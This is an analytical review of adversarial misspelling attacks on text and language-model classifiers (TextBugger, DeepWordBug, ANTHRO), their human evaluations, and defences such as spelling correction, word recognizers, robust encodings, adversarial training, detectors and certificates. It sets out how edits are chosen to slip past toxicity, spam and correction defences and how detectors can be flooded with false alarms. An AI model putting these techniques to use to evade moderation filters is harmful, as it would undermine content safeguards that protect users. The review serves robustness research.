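Li and colleagues therefore got better evidence from their human study, which used 500 original and 500 altered texts from the IMDB reviews and the Kaggle comments. Half of the altered texts came from white-box attacks and half from black-box attacks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, labelled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic. They also marked any words or expressions that looked suspicious or inappropriate. Each worker could label at most 20 texts, and the plan was for three workers to see each text. The study collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers.

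The workers labeled 95.5% of the original texts correctly, and 94.9% of the altered ones. These are probably shares of annotations, since neither percentage gives a whole number of texts out of 500. With roughly 1,590 annotations in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points, so the study found no clear effect of the attack on people's labels. Almost all the errors in both groups were on a few ambiguous texts.

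This is good evidence that successful TextBugger attacks usually preserve the label, but weaker evidence that people could read the misspelled words. The attack altered only a few words in a typical film review, so someone who skipped every misspelled word could often get the label right from the rest. A third group of texts, with the altered words blanked out, would have shown how much the misspelled words still contributed. The altered texts also included near-synonyms, so the 94.9% result is not for misspellings alone.

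The study used only altered texts that had fooled their target. This sample is appropriate for checking whether the successes were genuine, but it excludes the texts on which the attack failed. Those may have been harder to read, because the attack had usually altered more words before it stopped.

### Which edits readers noticed

The workers marked 30.1% of the bugs that TextBugger added and 38.0% of the existing errors, such as spelling and grammar mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that the edits are inconspicuous. This conclusion is fair for a single edit, since the workers were asked to look for problems and still missed most of them.

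But a text usually contains several edits. If each one had an independent 30.1% chance of being marked, the chance that at least one of four would be marked is

1 − 0.699⁴ = 0.76

and for ten edits it is 0.97. Real readers differ in how carefully they look, so the figures would be somewhat lower, but most altered texts probably contained something that a reader found odd.

The attack also introduced 65.5% of all the errors in the sample, and the original writers made the rest. If this count covers only the altered texts, the attack roughly tripled their number of errors. If it covers all thousand texts, and the original errors were spread evenly, the altered texts had nearly five times as many errors as the others.

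Readers noticed inserted spaces most often, then look-alike characters, and near-synonyms least. The look-alikes they caught were mostly zeros in place of "o", and they seldom caught a "1" in place of an "l". The overall rate of 30.1% includes near-synonyms, so the rate for misspellings alone must have been higher.

Inserted spaces and similar characters were also the bugs TextBugger chose most often against the commercial services, so the edits that lowered a classifier's confidence most were often the easiest for people to see.

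### DeepWordBug's examples

Gao and colleagues did not run a human study of DeepWordBug. They call readability subjective and believe most readers would understand the altered texts. To support this, they cite a 2006 psychology study by Rayner and colleagues, which they say found that people read paragraphs with swapped letters accurately and only about 11% more slowly.

That experiment supports the readability of only one of DeepWordBug's four edits, the swap, which keeps all of a word's letters. The other three change the letters. The main results against the word-level model, including the headline figure, used substitutions, which the reading research doesn't cover. That research also measured speed and comprehension, not whether readers would still call a review negative or an email legitimate.

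The examples that Gao and colleagues print vary greatly, and some are hardly changed. In a news item about a trial in Saudi Arabia, the attack replaced two letters with spaces, giving "co ld" and "ref rm", and the model reclassified the item from world news to science and technology. A reader would still see that it is about politics. In the refinancing advertisement mentioned earlier, only "nwes" and "thuosands" are misspelled.

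A legitimate Enron email about gas pipelines came out much less readable. It begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae" and later mentions "the east texma gsa ststem". By a count of the printed text, the attack misspelled 14 of the 23 words. Several of these are very short, which makes them hard to restore. For example, "as" became "bs", one "to" became "tp" and another became "tn". A patient reader can probably reconstruct the question, but much more slowly than normal.

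The average text was altered less heavily than this email, because thirty edits cover a smaller share of a longer message. Within that limit, the attack could still misspell about three quarters of the words in an average news item. Without ratings from readers, nobody can tell how many of DeepWordBug's successes resembled the Saudi news item and how many the email.

### Later checks on misspellings

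Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, put several attacks through the same human check. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, takes five language tasks from an existing collection and alters the texts with 14 methods. TextBugger supplies the typos. The altered texts had to pass these filters:

1. A text made to fool one of three models (BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models) also had to fool the other two.
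2. For attacks on words, at most 15% of the words could differ from the original.
3. Five people labelled the text, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

Wang and colleagues rejected about 90% of the altered texts, but most of those never reached an annotator. The first two filters removed around 60% to 80% of the texts, and a text that fails to fool a second model can still be perfectly readable. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the problem when it says that the rejected texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well. Of the remaining texts, around 30% to 40% were rejected because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. So people rejected at least roughly half of the texts they saw, a poor result for attacks that are supposed to preserve the label.

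These are averages over many kinds of attack. The separate figures for TextBugger and TextFooler show how misspellings compare with synonyms. Agreement is measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all annotators agree and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance:

| Task | Rejected, TextBugger | Rejected, TextFooler | Agreement, TextBugger | Agreement, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
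| SST-2 (film reviews) | 90.0% | 90.6% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 87.1% | 97.6% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| RTE (the same question, other texts) | 88.3% | 89.2% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 92.9% | 95.9% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 89.9% | 96.5% | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Agreement was measured before the human filtering. In all five tasks, annotators agreed more about TextBugger's texts than about those from any other word-level attack. Misspelling a word evidently left less doubt about the label than replacing it. The rejection rates on film reviews do not show this difference, since they are almost the same for both attacks and depend mostly on the automatic filters. Agreement on QNLI was low for every attack, which suggests the task was hard.

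Wang and colleagues call TextBugger the most effective and valid method across the tasks, with the highest success rate and the highest agreement after filtering. However, on film reviews, TextFooler and an attack on sentence structure had slightly higher success rates than TextBugger after filtering, and on QNLI another word-replacement attack had higher agreement.

They also report that a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority on 91% of TextBugger's film reviews after filtering. This figure can't be compared with the 94.9% in Li and colleagues' study, because the filter kept only texts on which at least four of five people agreed, so we would expect at least 80% for any attack.

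### Do the misspellings look human?

Le and colleagues asked about naturalness as well as meaning. Their attack, ANTHRO, uses only misspellings that people have written online. It searches a collection of more than 600,000 for those that sound like the target word, then uses the ones that lower the classifier's confidence most. A typical substitution is "dirrrty" for "dirty".

One study ran ANTHRO and TextBugger against BERT on 200 toxic comments and kept the comments on which both succeeded. Readers saw each original with its two altered versions and chose the version that better preserved the original's meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version that a person was more likely to have written. Both tasks included a "cannot decide" option. Some readers were Mechanical Turk workers and others were professional annotators.

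Le and colleagues report that ANTHRO beat TextBugger by over 50% on preserving meaning and 40% on looking human-written, and both differences were statistically significant. They seem to measure these percentages from a score of 0.5, which stands for a tie, so a 50% advantage would mean a score of about 0.75. It would not mean that TextBugger destroyed the meaning of half the comments. A choice between two versions also can't show whether the worse one is good enough.

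The readers said "faiilure" was easier to understand than TextBugger's "faioure", and that "edited" was unlikely to become "ewited" by accident. Some of TextBugger's edits produced other words, such as "garage" for "garbage" and "dub" for "dumb". Several readers judged by what they had seen in Reddit or YouTube comments, or searched Reddit for the spelling.

Le and colleagues also checked how many of the misspellings people use. They generated every variant of five offensive words that each attack could produce, and counted those that at least 50 Reddit commenters had written. TextBugger had 126 of 244 (51.6%), and ANTHRO had 82.4%. With a list of more than 3,000 offensive words and 34 million news comments, the shares were 7.1% for TextBugger and 55.7% for ANTHRO. ANTHRO was bound to do well because its misspellings come from similar comments. None of DeepWordBug's 31 variants turned up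 on Reddit, but the experiments used OpenAttack's version, which inserts look-alike symbols instead of ordinary typos.

The paper says that existing character attacks, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, generally assume that the meaning survives "without further evaluations". That is fair to DeepWordBug, but TextBugger's inventors had tested it on people. The two studies' results are compatible, because readers can recognise a toxic comment as toxic despite TextBugger's edits and still prefer a version with more familiar misspellings.

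### Why results for synonyms don't carry over

Human checks of synonym attacks concern a different failure. Readers can usually spot a misspelling and restore the intended word, but a synonym looks right, so they have no reason to suspect that the writer used another word.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare original and altered texts and rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both well below the researchers' minimum of 4. Two of the researchers, Lanchantin and Qi, had helped to invent DeepWordBug, whose altered texts had not been tested this way.

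*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a better result for another word-replacement attack. On IMDB reviews, people's accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered texts than on the originals. This doesn't contradict the low ratings for TextFooler, because a text can lose part of its meaning and keep its label. If "superb" becomes "decent", the review is still positive, but the praise is weaker.

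In the grey-box study, which used 50 altered texts per method, people rated TextFooler's texts as the most natural and the closest to the originals, but another attack preserved the sentiment better. A researcher who measured only similarity would therefore have chosen the wrong attack for testing a sentiment classifier.

### Whether a visible edit counts as adversarial

Gao and colleagues say early in the DeepWordBug paper that they want changes people can't perceive, but they later concede that some may not consider their texts true adversarial examples because the edits are perceptible. They reply that the texts meet the formal definition, which requires a change below a set size and a different output from the model. More importantly, they argue, the altered text means the same to a person as the original, so the model should give it the same label.

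This is a good argument when the label depends only on a text's meaning. An insult with one wrong letter is still an insult, and its target will understand it. AdvGLUE likewise keeps texts with obvious typos as long as the annotators agree on the label. Requiring invisible edits would also exclude nearly every attack on text, because small changes to text are usually easy to see, as Li and colleagues note.

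Le and colleagues require an attack to be stealthy, as well as to fool the classifier and preserve the text's meaning, because a moderator or an automatic filter can remove a comment that is obviously machine-made. Stealth matters most to someone who wants to post thousands of altered texts. People make typos all the time, so a single one is unlikely to reveal an attack, but the same unusual misspelling in hundreds of comments might.

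Stealth is better treated as a separate property of an attack than as part of the definition. A classifier that labels an insult harmless because of a visible typo has made a mistake, even if a moderator later removes the comment. But the formal definition is too weak on its own because it doesn't limit the size of the change, and thirty edits can leave a short text barely legible.

Gao and colleagues' reply also fails where spelling is itself evidence for the label. The model gave the garbled Enron email a spam score of 1.00, and a person who received it from a stranger might well consider it spam too. The meaning hasn't changed, but it is reasonable to distrust heavily misspelled mail. To count that result as a classifier error, researchers would have to find that people who hadn't seen the original still considered the altered email legitimate.

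## Defences and how much they recover

The reported benefit of a defence depends on whether the attacker chose the misspellings before or after it was installed. In a static test, researchers attack the undefended classifier, save the altered texts, and check how many still fool the classifier once the defence is in place. In an adaptive test, they install the defence first and attack the classifier and defence together, so the attack can search for misspellings that also get past the defence.

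Suppose a website puts a spelling corrector in front of its film-review classifier. An attack on the classifier without the corrector had produced "The plot is boirng". The corrector restores "boring", and a static test, which reuses the old misspellings, counts this as a full recovery. But an attacker who queries the defended system sees that "boirng" no longer lowers the score and tries a different edit. Deleting the "o" gives "bring", which a simple corrector leaves unchanged because it is a word, and the label may change again.

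Even an adaptive test can flatter a defence. Pruthi and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier C as

R = average over all texts x of min 1[C(x′) = y], with x′ ranging over A(x)

Here y is the correct label, A(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, and 1[…] is 1 if the classifier labels a version correctly and 0 otherwise. A text counts towards R only if the classifier labels every permitted version correctly. An attack that can't try them all may miss a version the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on R.

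### Correcting the spelling first

Gao and colleagues ran DeepWordBug's altered AG's News texts through a corrector from a Python package and gave the results to the same word-level LSTM, which was a static test. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 88.45%:

| Edits per chosen word | Under attack | After correction | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28% | 82.07% | 92% |
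| One swap | 14.77% | 77.34% | 85% |
| One substitution | 12.28% | 74.85% | 82% |
| One deletion | 14.06% | 62.43% | 65% |
| Two substitutions | 11.90% | 54.54% | 56% |
| Two deletions | 14.25% | 33.67% | 26% |

Insertions are probably easiest to undo because all the original letters are still there. A deletion removes information and leaves a shorter string, which tends to have more real words close to it. With two letters missing, the nearest word is often the wrong one. For example, deleting the "o" and "i" from "boring" gives "brng", which is one edit from "bring" and two from "boring".

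A second deletion lowers the model's accuracy by another 29 points when the corrector is in place, though it gained the attacker nothing against the undefended model. An attacker can choose the kind of edit, so the 33.67% is a better measure of this defence than the 82.07%, although words with two letters missing are also harder for people to read.

Li and colleagues used a stronger tool, a Microsoft service that takes the surrounding words into account. This was also a static test. TextBugger's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% for Amazon's service on IMDB reviews, but only from 60.1% to 35.6% for Perspective on toxic comments. The averages over the five systems tested on each collection work out as follows:

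| Texts | TextBugger, before | After correction | DeepWordBug, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5% | 24.7% | 53.9% | 13.5% |
| MR | 88.7% | 33.0% | 63.1% | 18.1% |
| Toxic comments | 66.1% | 32.5% | 41.4% | 20.0% |

Li and colleagues point out that TextBugger still succeeds more often than DeepWordBug after spelling correction. But correction removed about the same share of both attacks' successes on IMDB (73% and 75%) and on the comments (51% and 52%), so TextBugger's remaining lead comes mostly from its higher success rate before correction.

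The spelling checker corrected inserted spaces most often in the film reviews and deletions most often in the comments. It corrected fewer than 10% of the near-synonyms, because words such as "silly" are spelled correctly. An attacker who knew about the checker could use more near-synonyms, as Li and colleagues note, but with a greater risk of changing the text's meaning.

Recovery is weaker on toxic comments, possibly because general-purpose spelling checkers often avoid suggesting obscene words. They might leave a misspelled swear word alone or replace it with a harmless word.

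Gao and colleagues say spelling correction also slows the system down considerably, because their corrector couldn't process texts in batches. They warn that it can remove odd spellings that might have revealed a malicious message.

A spelling corrector helped much less under renewed attack. Pruthi and colleagues tested After the Deadline, which they considered the best free corrector, on single-sentence film reviews. When the attacker chose one edit per review, the corrector raised BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 67.0% but lowered a word-level network's from 58.6% to 55.8%. The drop suggests that the attack searched again with the corrector in place, since a corrector would be unlikely to reduce accuracy on the original misspellings. A corrector can turn a misspelling into any of several wrong words instead of one unknown token, which gives the attacker more options.

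### Recognizing words from their letters

As a defence against misspelling attacks, Pruthi and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize misspelled words. They placed it in front of the classifier, which receives the network's output instead of the original text.

The recognizer extends a semi-character model by Sakaguchi and colleagues, which describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between:

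| Word | First | Inner letters | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| boring | b | i, n, o, r | g |
| boirng | b | i, n, o, r | g |
| borng | b | n, o, r | g |
| borring | b | i, n, o, r, r | g |

Swapping a word's inner letters has no effect on the recognizer, because "boring" and "boirng" have the same description. For other edits, the recognizer has to infer the word. It uses a small LSTM that reads the descriptions of all the words in the sentence, in both directions, and picks a word for each position from a list of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to predict the original words in film reviews from misspelled versions. The training needs no sentiment labels, so the same recognizer can serve several classifiers.

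About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews. When the recognizer can't identify a word, it answers "unknown", and the system needs a backoff, a rule for what to do next. Pruthi and colleagues compared three:

- **Pass-through** gives the classifier the word as the writer spelled it.
- **A background model** is a second recognizer, trained on a larger collection of film reviews, with a list of more than 78,000 words.
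- **A neutral word** such as "a" replaces the unrecognized word.

The background model made the recognizer more accurate, but the neutral word gave the best protection. These are the results for BERT, whose accuracy without the defence was 90.3% on unaltered reviews, 45.8% after one chosen edit and 24.6% after two:

| Backoff | Words wrong | Sensitivity | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
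| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Backing off to the neutral word recovers about two thirds of the accuracy BERT loses to a single edit, but lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews by 2 points. Against swaps alone, BERT scores 88.3%, the same as without an attack, because neither the recognizer nor the backoff passes the swapped word on to BERT.

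Sensitivity explains why the most accurate recognizer isn't the most robust. It measures how many different inputs an attacker can produce at the classifier by misspelling a word:

sensitivity = average of (number of distinct classifier inputs / number of misspellings)

Suppose an attacker tries ten misspellings of "boring". The recognizer restores seven, mistakes one for "bring" and fails to recognize two. With pass-through, BERT receives "boring", "bring" and two odd strings, so there are four distinct inputs and the sensitivity is 40%. With the neutral word, both unrecognized misspellings become "a", so there are three distinct inputs and the sensitivity is 30%. The recognizer makes the same mistakes in both cases, but the neutral word leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to exploit.

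Sensitivity is only useful for comparing defences against the same kind of edit, because it depends on how many such edits a word allows. With the neutral word, it is 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although swaps are harmless. A word allows few swaps and many insertions. Even a perfect recognizer produces one output, so its sensitivity to six swaps would be 1/6, or 17%.

Backing off to a neutral word can also damage correct text. On MRPC, it replaced some correctly spelled names, which lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentence pairs from 89% to 84%. Pass-through kept accuracy on unaltered pairs at 89% and scored 84.5% after one edit, compared with 60% for undefended BERT. The test used only 200 pairs, but it suggests that the best backoff depends on how much the task relies on rare words.

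Jones and colleagues later tested the defence against a stronger attack, which could make one edit in every word instead of one or two in the whole text. They retrained the recognizer for each of six tasks and used the neutral word. Accuracy fell to 53.2% on film reviews and to an average of 35.3% over the six tasks. Their attack tried only a handful of misspellings per word, so the true figures are probably lower. The 75% therefore applies to an attacker who may alter a single word, a much tighter limit than DeepWordBug or TextBugger has.

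### Choosing a model that reads letters

One could also do without a recognizer and choose a classifier that reads the letters itself. Pruthi and colleagues compared four kinds of input under renewed attack, with the neutral-word recognizer and without it:

| The classifier reads | No attack | One edit | Two edits | One edit, defended | Two edits, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
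| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| Fragments (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The character-level model, which receives every misspelling as a different input, lost more than half of its accuracy to one edit, while the word-level model lost about a quarter. Two edits left every undefended model well below the roughly 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two classes, so Pruthi and colleagues understate the damage when they describe it as a fall to random guessing.

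The character-level model was small and already the weakest of the four before the attack, so these results don't rule out a larger one as a defence. Lees and colleagues' byte-level model recovered fully after further training, but only in a test with random changes.

Without a recognizer, BERT did worse under attack than the simple word-level network, but with one it did better than all the other models. The recognizer removes most of the extra options an attacker has against BERT and preserves the model's advantage in interpreting the sentence.

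### Giving a word and its typos the same code

Jones and colleagues' own defence, robust encodings, assigns every word a code so that the word's likely typos mostly get the same code. The classifier sees only the codes, and the defence doesn't try to restore the original word.

Different words can share typos, which makes it difficult to give each word and its typos their own code. If every typo of "boring" gets the same code as "boring", then "bring" must get that code too, and so must every word that shares a typo with "bring". The simplest version of the defence gives one code to each group of words connected by a chain of shared typos. A typo then almost never changes the code, but many unrelated words become indistinguishable.

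A second version balances two aims, stability and fidelity. Stability is high if the typos of a word lead to few codes:

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

where ρ(w) is how common the word w is and B(w) is the set of codes that its typos can reach. Fidelity is high if common words keep codes of their own:

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) · ‖v_w − μ_c‖²

Each word has its own vector v_w, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 elsewhere, and μ_c is the average vector of the words that share a code, weighted by how common they are. Suppose that "bring" and "boring" share a code and "bring" is nine times as common. Their average vector then has 0.1 in the position for "boring" and 0.9 in the position for "bring". The squared distance from this average is 1.62 for "boring" and 0.02 for "bring", so the rare word accounts for nearly all the loss. A classifier trained on such codes would treat the shared code mostly as "bring".

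The method starts with a separate code for each of 100,000 common words. It keeps merging the two groups whose union most improves

Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab

and stops when no merger helps. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3 after trying different values on film reviews. A misspelled string that isn't on the list gets the code of the most common word it could be a typo of. If there is no such word, it gets a special code for unknown strings. Each group's most common word stands for its code, so BERT can still use what it learned in pretraining.

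This makes it possible to calculate robust accuracy exactly. A film review in their test has about 10⁹⁷ permitted versions on average, far too many to try, but each review's versions produce very few different sequences of codes. For 66% of the reviews, every version produces the same sequence. The researchers could therefore run the classifier on all the sequences for a review and count the review as correct only if the classifier got every one right.

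The results for BERT, with one edit allowed in every word and the first and last letters fixed, were:

| Defence | Six tasks, no attack | Six tasks, attacked | Film reviews, no attack | Film reviews, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | 93.8% | 8.7% |
| Random typos in training | 83.1% | 12.2% | 92.2% | 17.1% |
| Word recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% | 89.6% | 53.2% |
| Encodings, connected groups | 72.7% | 70.0% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
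| Encodings, balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% | 80.7% |

The accuracies under attack are exact for the encodings but upper limits for the other systems, so the gap between the balanced encodings and the word recognizer is at least 36 points.

The balanced encodings lower accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points on average, from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI. On film reviews, they raise BERT's error rate on unaltered texts from 6.2% to 16.9%. If every mistake is equally bad, the encodings are worthwhile only when attackers alter more than about 13% of the reviews, because below that they cause more mistakes on unaltered reviews than they prevent on altered ones. A moderation service might accept more mistakes overall if missed threats matter more than wrongly removed comments.

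Some of this loss comes from using one set of codes for every task. The fidelity formula weights words by frequency, but in film reviews "boring" matters far more than its frequency suggests. Jones and colleagues wanted codes that anyone could reuse without designing a new defence for each task. They also encode each word without looking at its neighbours, and they suggest using context as a promising next step.

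The defence loses much less accuracy on unattacked text if the attacker may only rearrange a word's inner letters. The word's first letter, last letter and sorted inner letters then stay the same, so they can serve as its code. With these codes, BERT scored 81.4% on average over the six tasks, with or without an attack. Undefended BERT fell from 86.2% to 15.7% under attack.

### Training on misspelled texts

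Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the input. Researchers run an attack on texts from the training set, give the altered texts their correct labels and train the model on them along with the originals.

Gao and colleagues altered 20,000 texts with DeepWordBug and trained a model on them and their originals for ten rounds. The model's accuracy on DeepWordBug's texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on normal texts fell slightly. Li and colleagues added 2,000 TextBugger texts to the training data of nine models. Before this training, TextBugger's white-box attack succeeded on 82% to 95% of the texts it tried. Afterwards, between 11.0% and 28.0% of the altered texts still fooled the models. Accuracy on unaltered toxic comments changed little, ranging from a 2.4-point fall to a 1.6-point rise.

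Both are static results, and with a word-level model they may not hold against a new attack. Such a model can't learn to recognise "boirng", because it receives only the unknown token. It can learn to rely less on words like "boring" and more on the rest of the review, which helps with texts already altered by damaging "boring". But an attacker who searches again would find the words the model now relies on and damage those. The model may also learn what an unknown token usually stands for in altered texts, and that association is harder to attack.

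Morris and colleagues tested an LSTM with TextAttack and ran the attacks again after training. Their training procedure also renews the altered texts at intervals, so that they keep up with the model's current weaknesses. The columns on the right give the accuracy under three attacks:

| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | Attack by Pruthi and colleagues | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.30% | 23.46% | 59.01% | 2.23% |
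| DeepWordBug texts, 20 rounds | 76.38% | 35.07% | 57.08% | 4.78% |
| DeepWordBug texts, 75 rounds | 73.16% | 44.74% | 58.28% | 13.42% |
| TextFooler texts, 20 rounds | 61.85% | 40.09% | 52.60% | 29.63% |

Training on DeepWordBug's texts nearly doubled accuracy under a fresh DeepWordBug attack and cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 39%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 4 points. The gain is smaller than the static tests suggest.

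The training didn't improve accuracy under the other misspelling attack, although both attacks produce similar typos. With the same number of rounds, training on TextFooler's synonyms protected better against DeepWordBug than training on DeepWordBug's own texts (40.09% compared with 35.07%). However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 15 points. This suggests that the model learned to depend less on single words, not anything specific to misspellings.

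These results look weaker than those of Gao and colleagues partly because of the renewed attack and partly because Morris and colleagues trained their LSTM on only 3,000 short film reviews, whereas Gao and colleagues used much larger collections. Nobody ran both kinds of test on the same model, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the renewed attack.

Adversarial training barely helped BERT. Pruthi and colleagues trained it repeatedly on texts that fooled its current version, but its accuracy after one adversarial edit rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. After two edits, accuracy was lower than without the training. The model learned the altered training texts well but didn't generalise to new words in the test reviews. This is consistent with how BERT processes misspellings, since it splits them into fragments and training can't cover every possible sequence of fragments.

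Adding random typos to the training data takes less computation than repeatedly attacking the model during training, but it was no more effective. Across the six tasks tested by Jones and colleagues, it raised average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2%, but on one task, MRPC, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 1.0%.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector doesn't need to find the right label. It only has to flag suspicious texts, so that a person can look at them.

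The simplest detector would flag every text that the classifier labels with low confidence. Gao and colleagues considered this and found it unpromising, because most of their successful attacks on the Enron emails left the classifier with high confidence in the wrong class. The detector might work better against an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, since confidence is then often low. But such an attack could continue until confidence is high enough to avoid being flagged.

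Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look inside the model instead. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It ranks the words of the text by importance, using the classifier's gradients.
2. It hides each of the top 20 words in turn behind a mask symbol.
3. It measures how far each change moves the vector that represents the text, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
4. It passes these distances and the importance scores, in the order of the words, to a small LSTM that decides whether someone has altered the text.

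Tuck and Verma call the distance "sensitivity", but it is unrelated to the measure of the same name for word recognizers. The distance averaged 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones.

In tests on DeepWordBug, the detector correctly judged whether a text had been altered between 89.5% and 96.8% of the time, across three collections and two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Half of the texts were altered, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

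That balance makes the figures look better than they would in use. Suppose that one text in a hundred is altered and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of both altered and unaltered texts. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 altered ones and 495 of the 9,900 others. About 84% of the texts flagged for moderators would be false alarms.

It is also unclear what the detector responds to in misspelled texts. Tuck and Verma expected detection to work best when the ranking put the altered words at the top. This held for attacks that swap whole words, but not for DeepWordBug (a correlation of −0.10). On IMDB, a version of the detector that masked randomly chosen words was right about 93% of the time, nearly as often as the version that used gradients. The detector may be reacting to how odd a text with many misspellings is overall. If so, it might also flag texts whose misspellings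 are accidental, which would need a separate test.

A detector trained only on DeepWordBug's texts did fairly well on TextFooler's, with an F1 score of 0.875. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are altered with the share of altered texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) It scored only 0.649 on texts from BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to find replacement words that are likely in context. The owner of a service would therefore want to train the detector on examples of several attacks. The detector also needs the classifier's gradients and internal vectors, which the owner can access but a customer who only sends texts can't.

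The attacks in these tests aimed to fool only the classifier, so the results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to avoid detection. An attacker can also try to cause false alarms so that people stop trusting the detector and ignore it even when it catches real attacks. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) lowered the average accuracy of three other detectors by about 20 to 71 points, depending on the detector and the collection, while the classifiers remained correct. A simple check of the classifier's confidence reversed much of the damage. Rusert altered texts at the word level and didn't test GPS, so the size of the effect on a detector of misspellings is unknown.

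### Guarantees and what they cover

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a text will alter its label. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because a classifier may withstand every permitted change to a text that has no certificate.

In 2019, Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation to certify that misspellings couldn't change a classifier's label. The method replaces each number that the misspellings could affect with a range covering its possible values. It then calculates a range for each later number, layer by layer. If the final range for the probability of "negative" is 0.6 to 0.9, none of the misspellings can change that label. If the range is 0.3 to 0.95, the method can't certify the text, though possibly no actual misspelling brings the probability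 below 0.5.

The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so the method suits small networks. Jones and colleagues explain that it doesn't work for BERT, partly because different misspellings of a word split into different numbers of fragments. Robust encodings avoid the problem, because they check every possible sequence of codes and treat the classifier behind them as a black box. The two guarantees compare as follows on film reviews, with the figures that Jones and colleagues give for both:

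| | Interval bounds | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Convolutional network | BERT |
| Permitted changes | Up to three character substitutions | One insertion, deletion, substitution or swap in every word, with the first and last letters fixed |
| Guaranteed accuracy | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| Accuracy without an attack | Below 80.7% | 83.1% |

Neither guarantee covers every edit that DeepWordBug and TextBugger can make. The guarantee from robust encodings doesn't cover two deletions in one word, inserted spaces, zeros in place of "o", near-synonyms, or changes to the first or last letter, such as DeepWordBug's "woulg".

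The defence can fail in the same way as a simple corrector when a typo falls outside its limits, for example by changing a word's first letter. If someone hits the key next to "b" and writes "The plot is voring", a person still reads "boring". The encoding matches "voring" only to words that begin with "v" and end with "g", so it replaces it with "voting", and the classifier receives the review without its most negative word.
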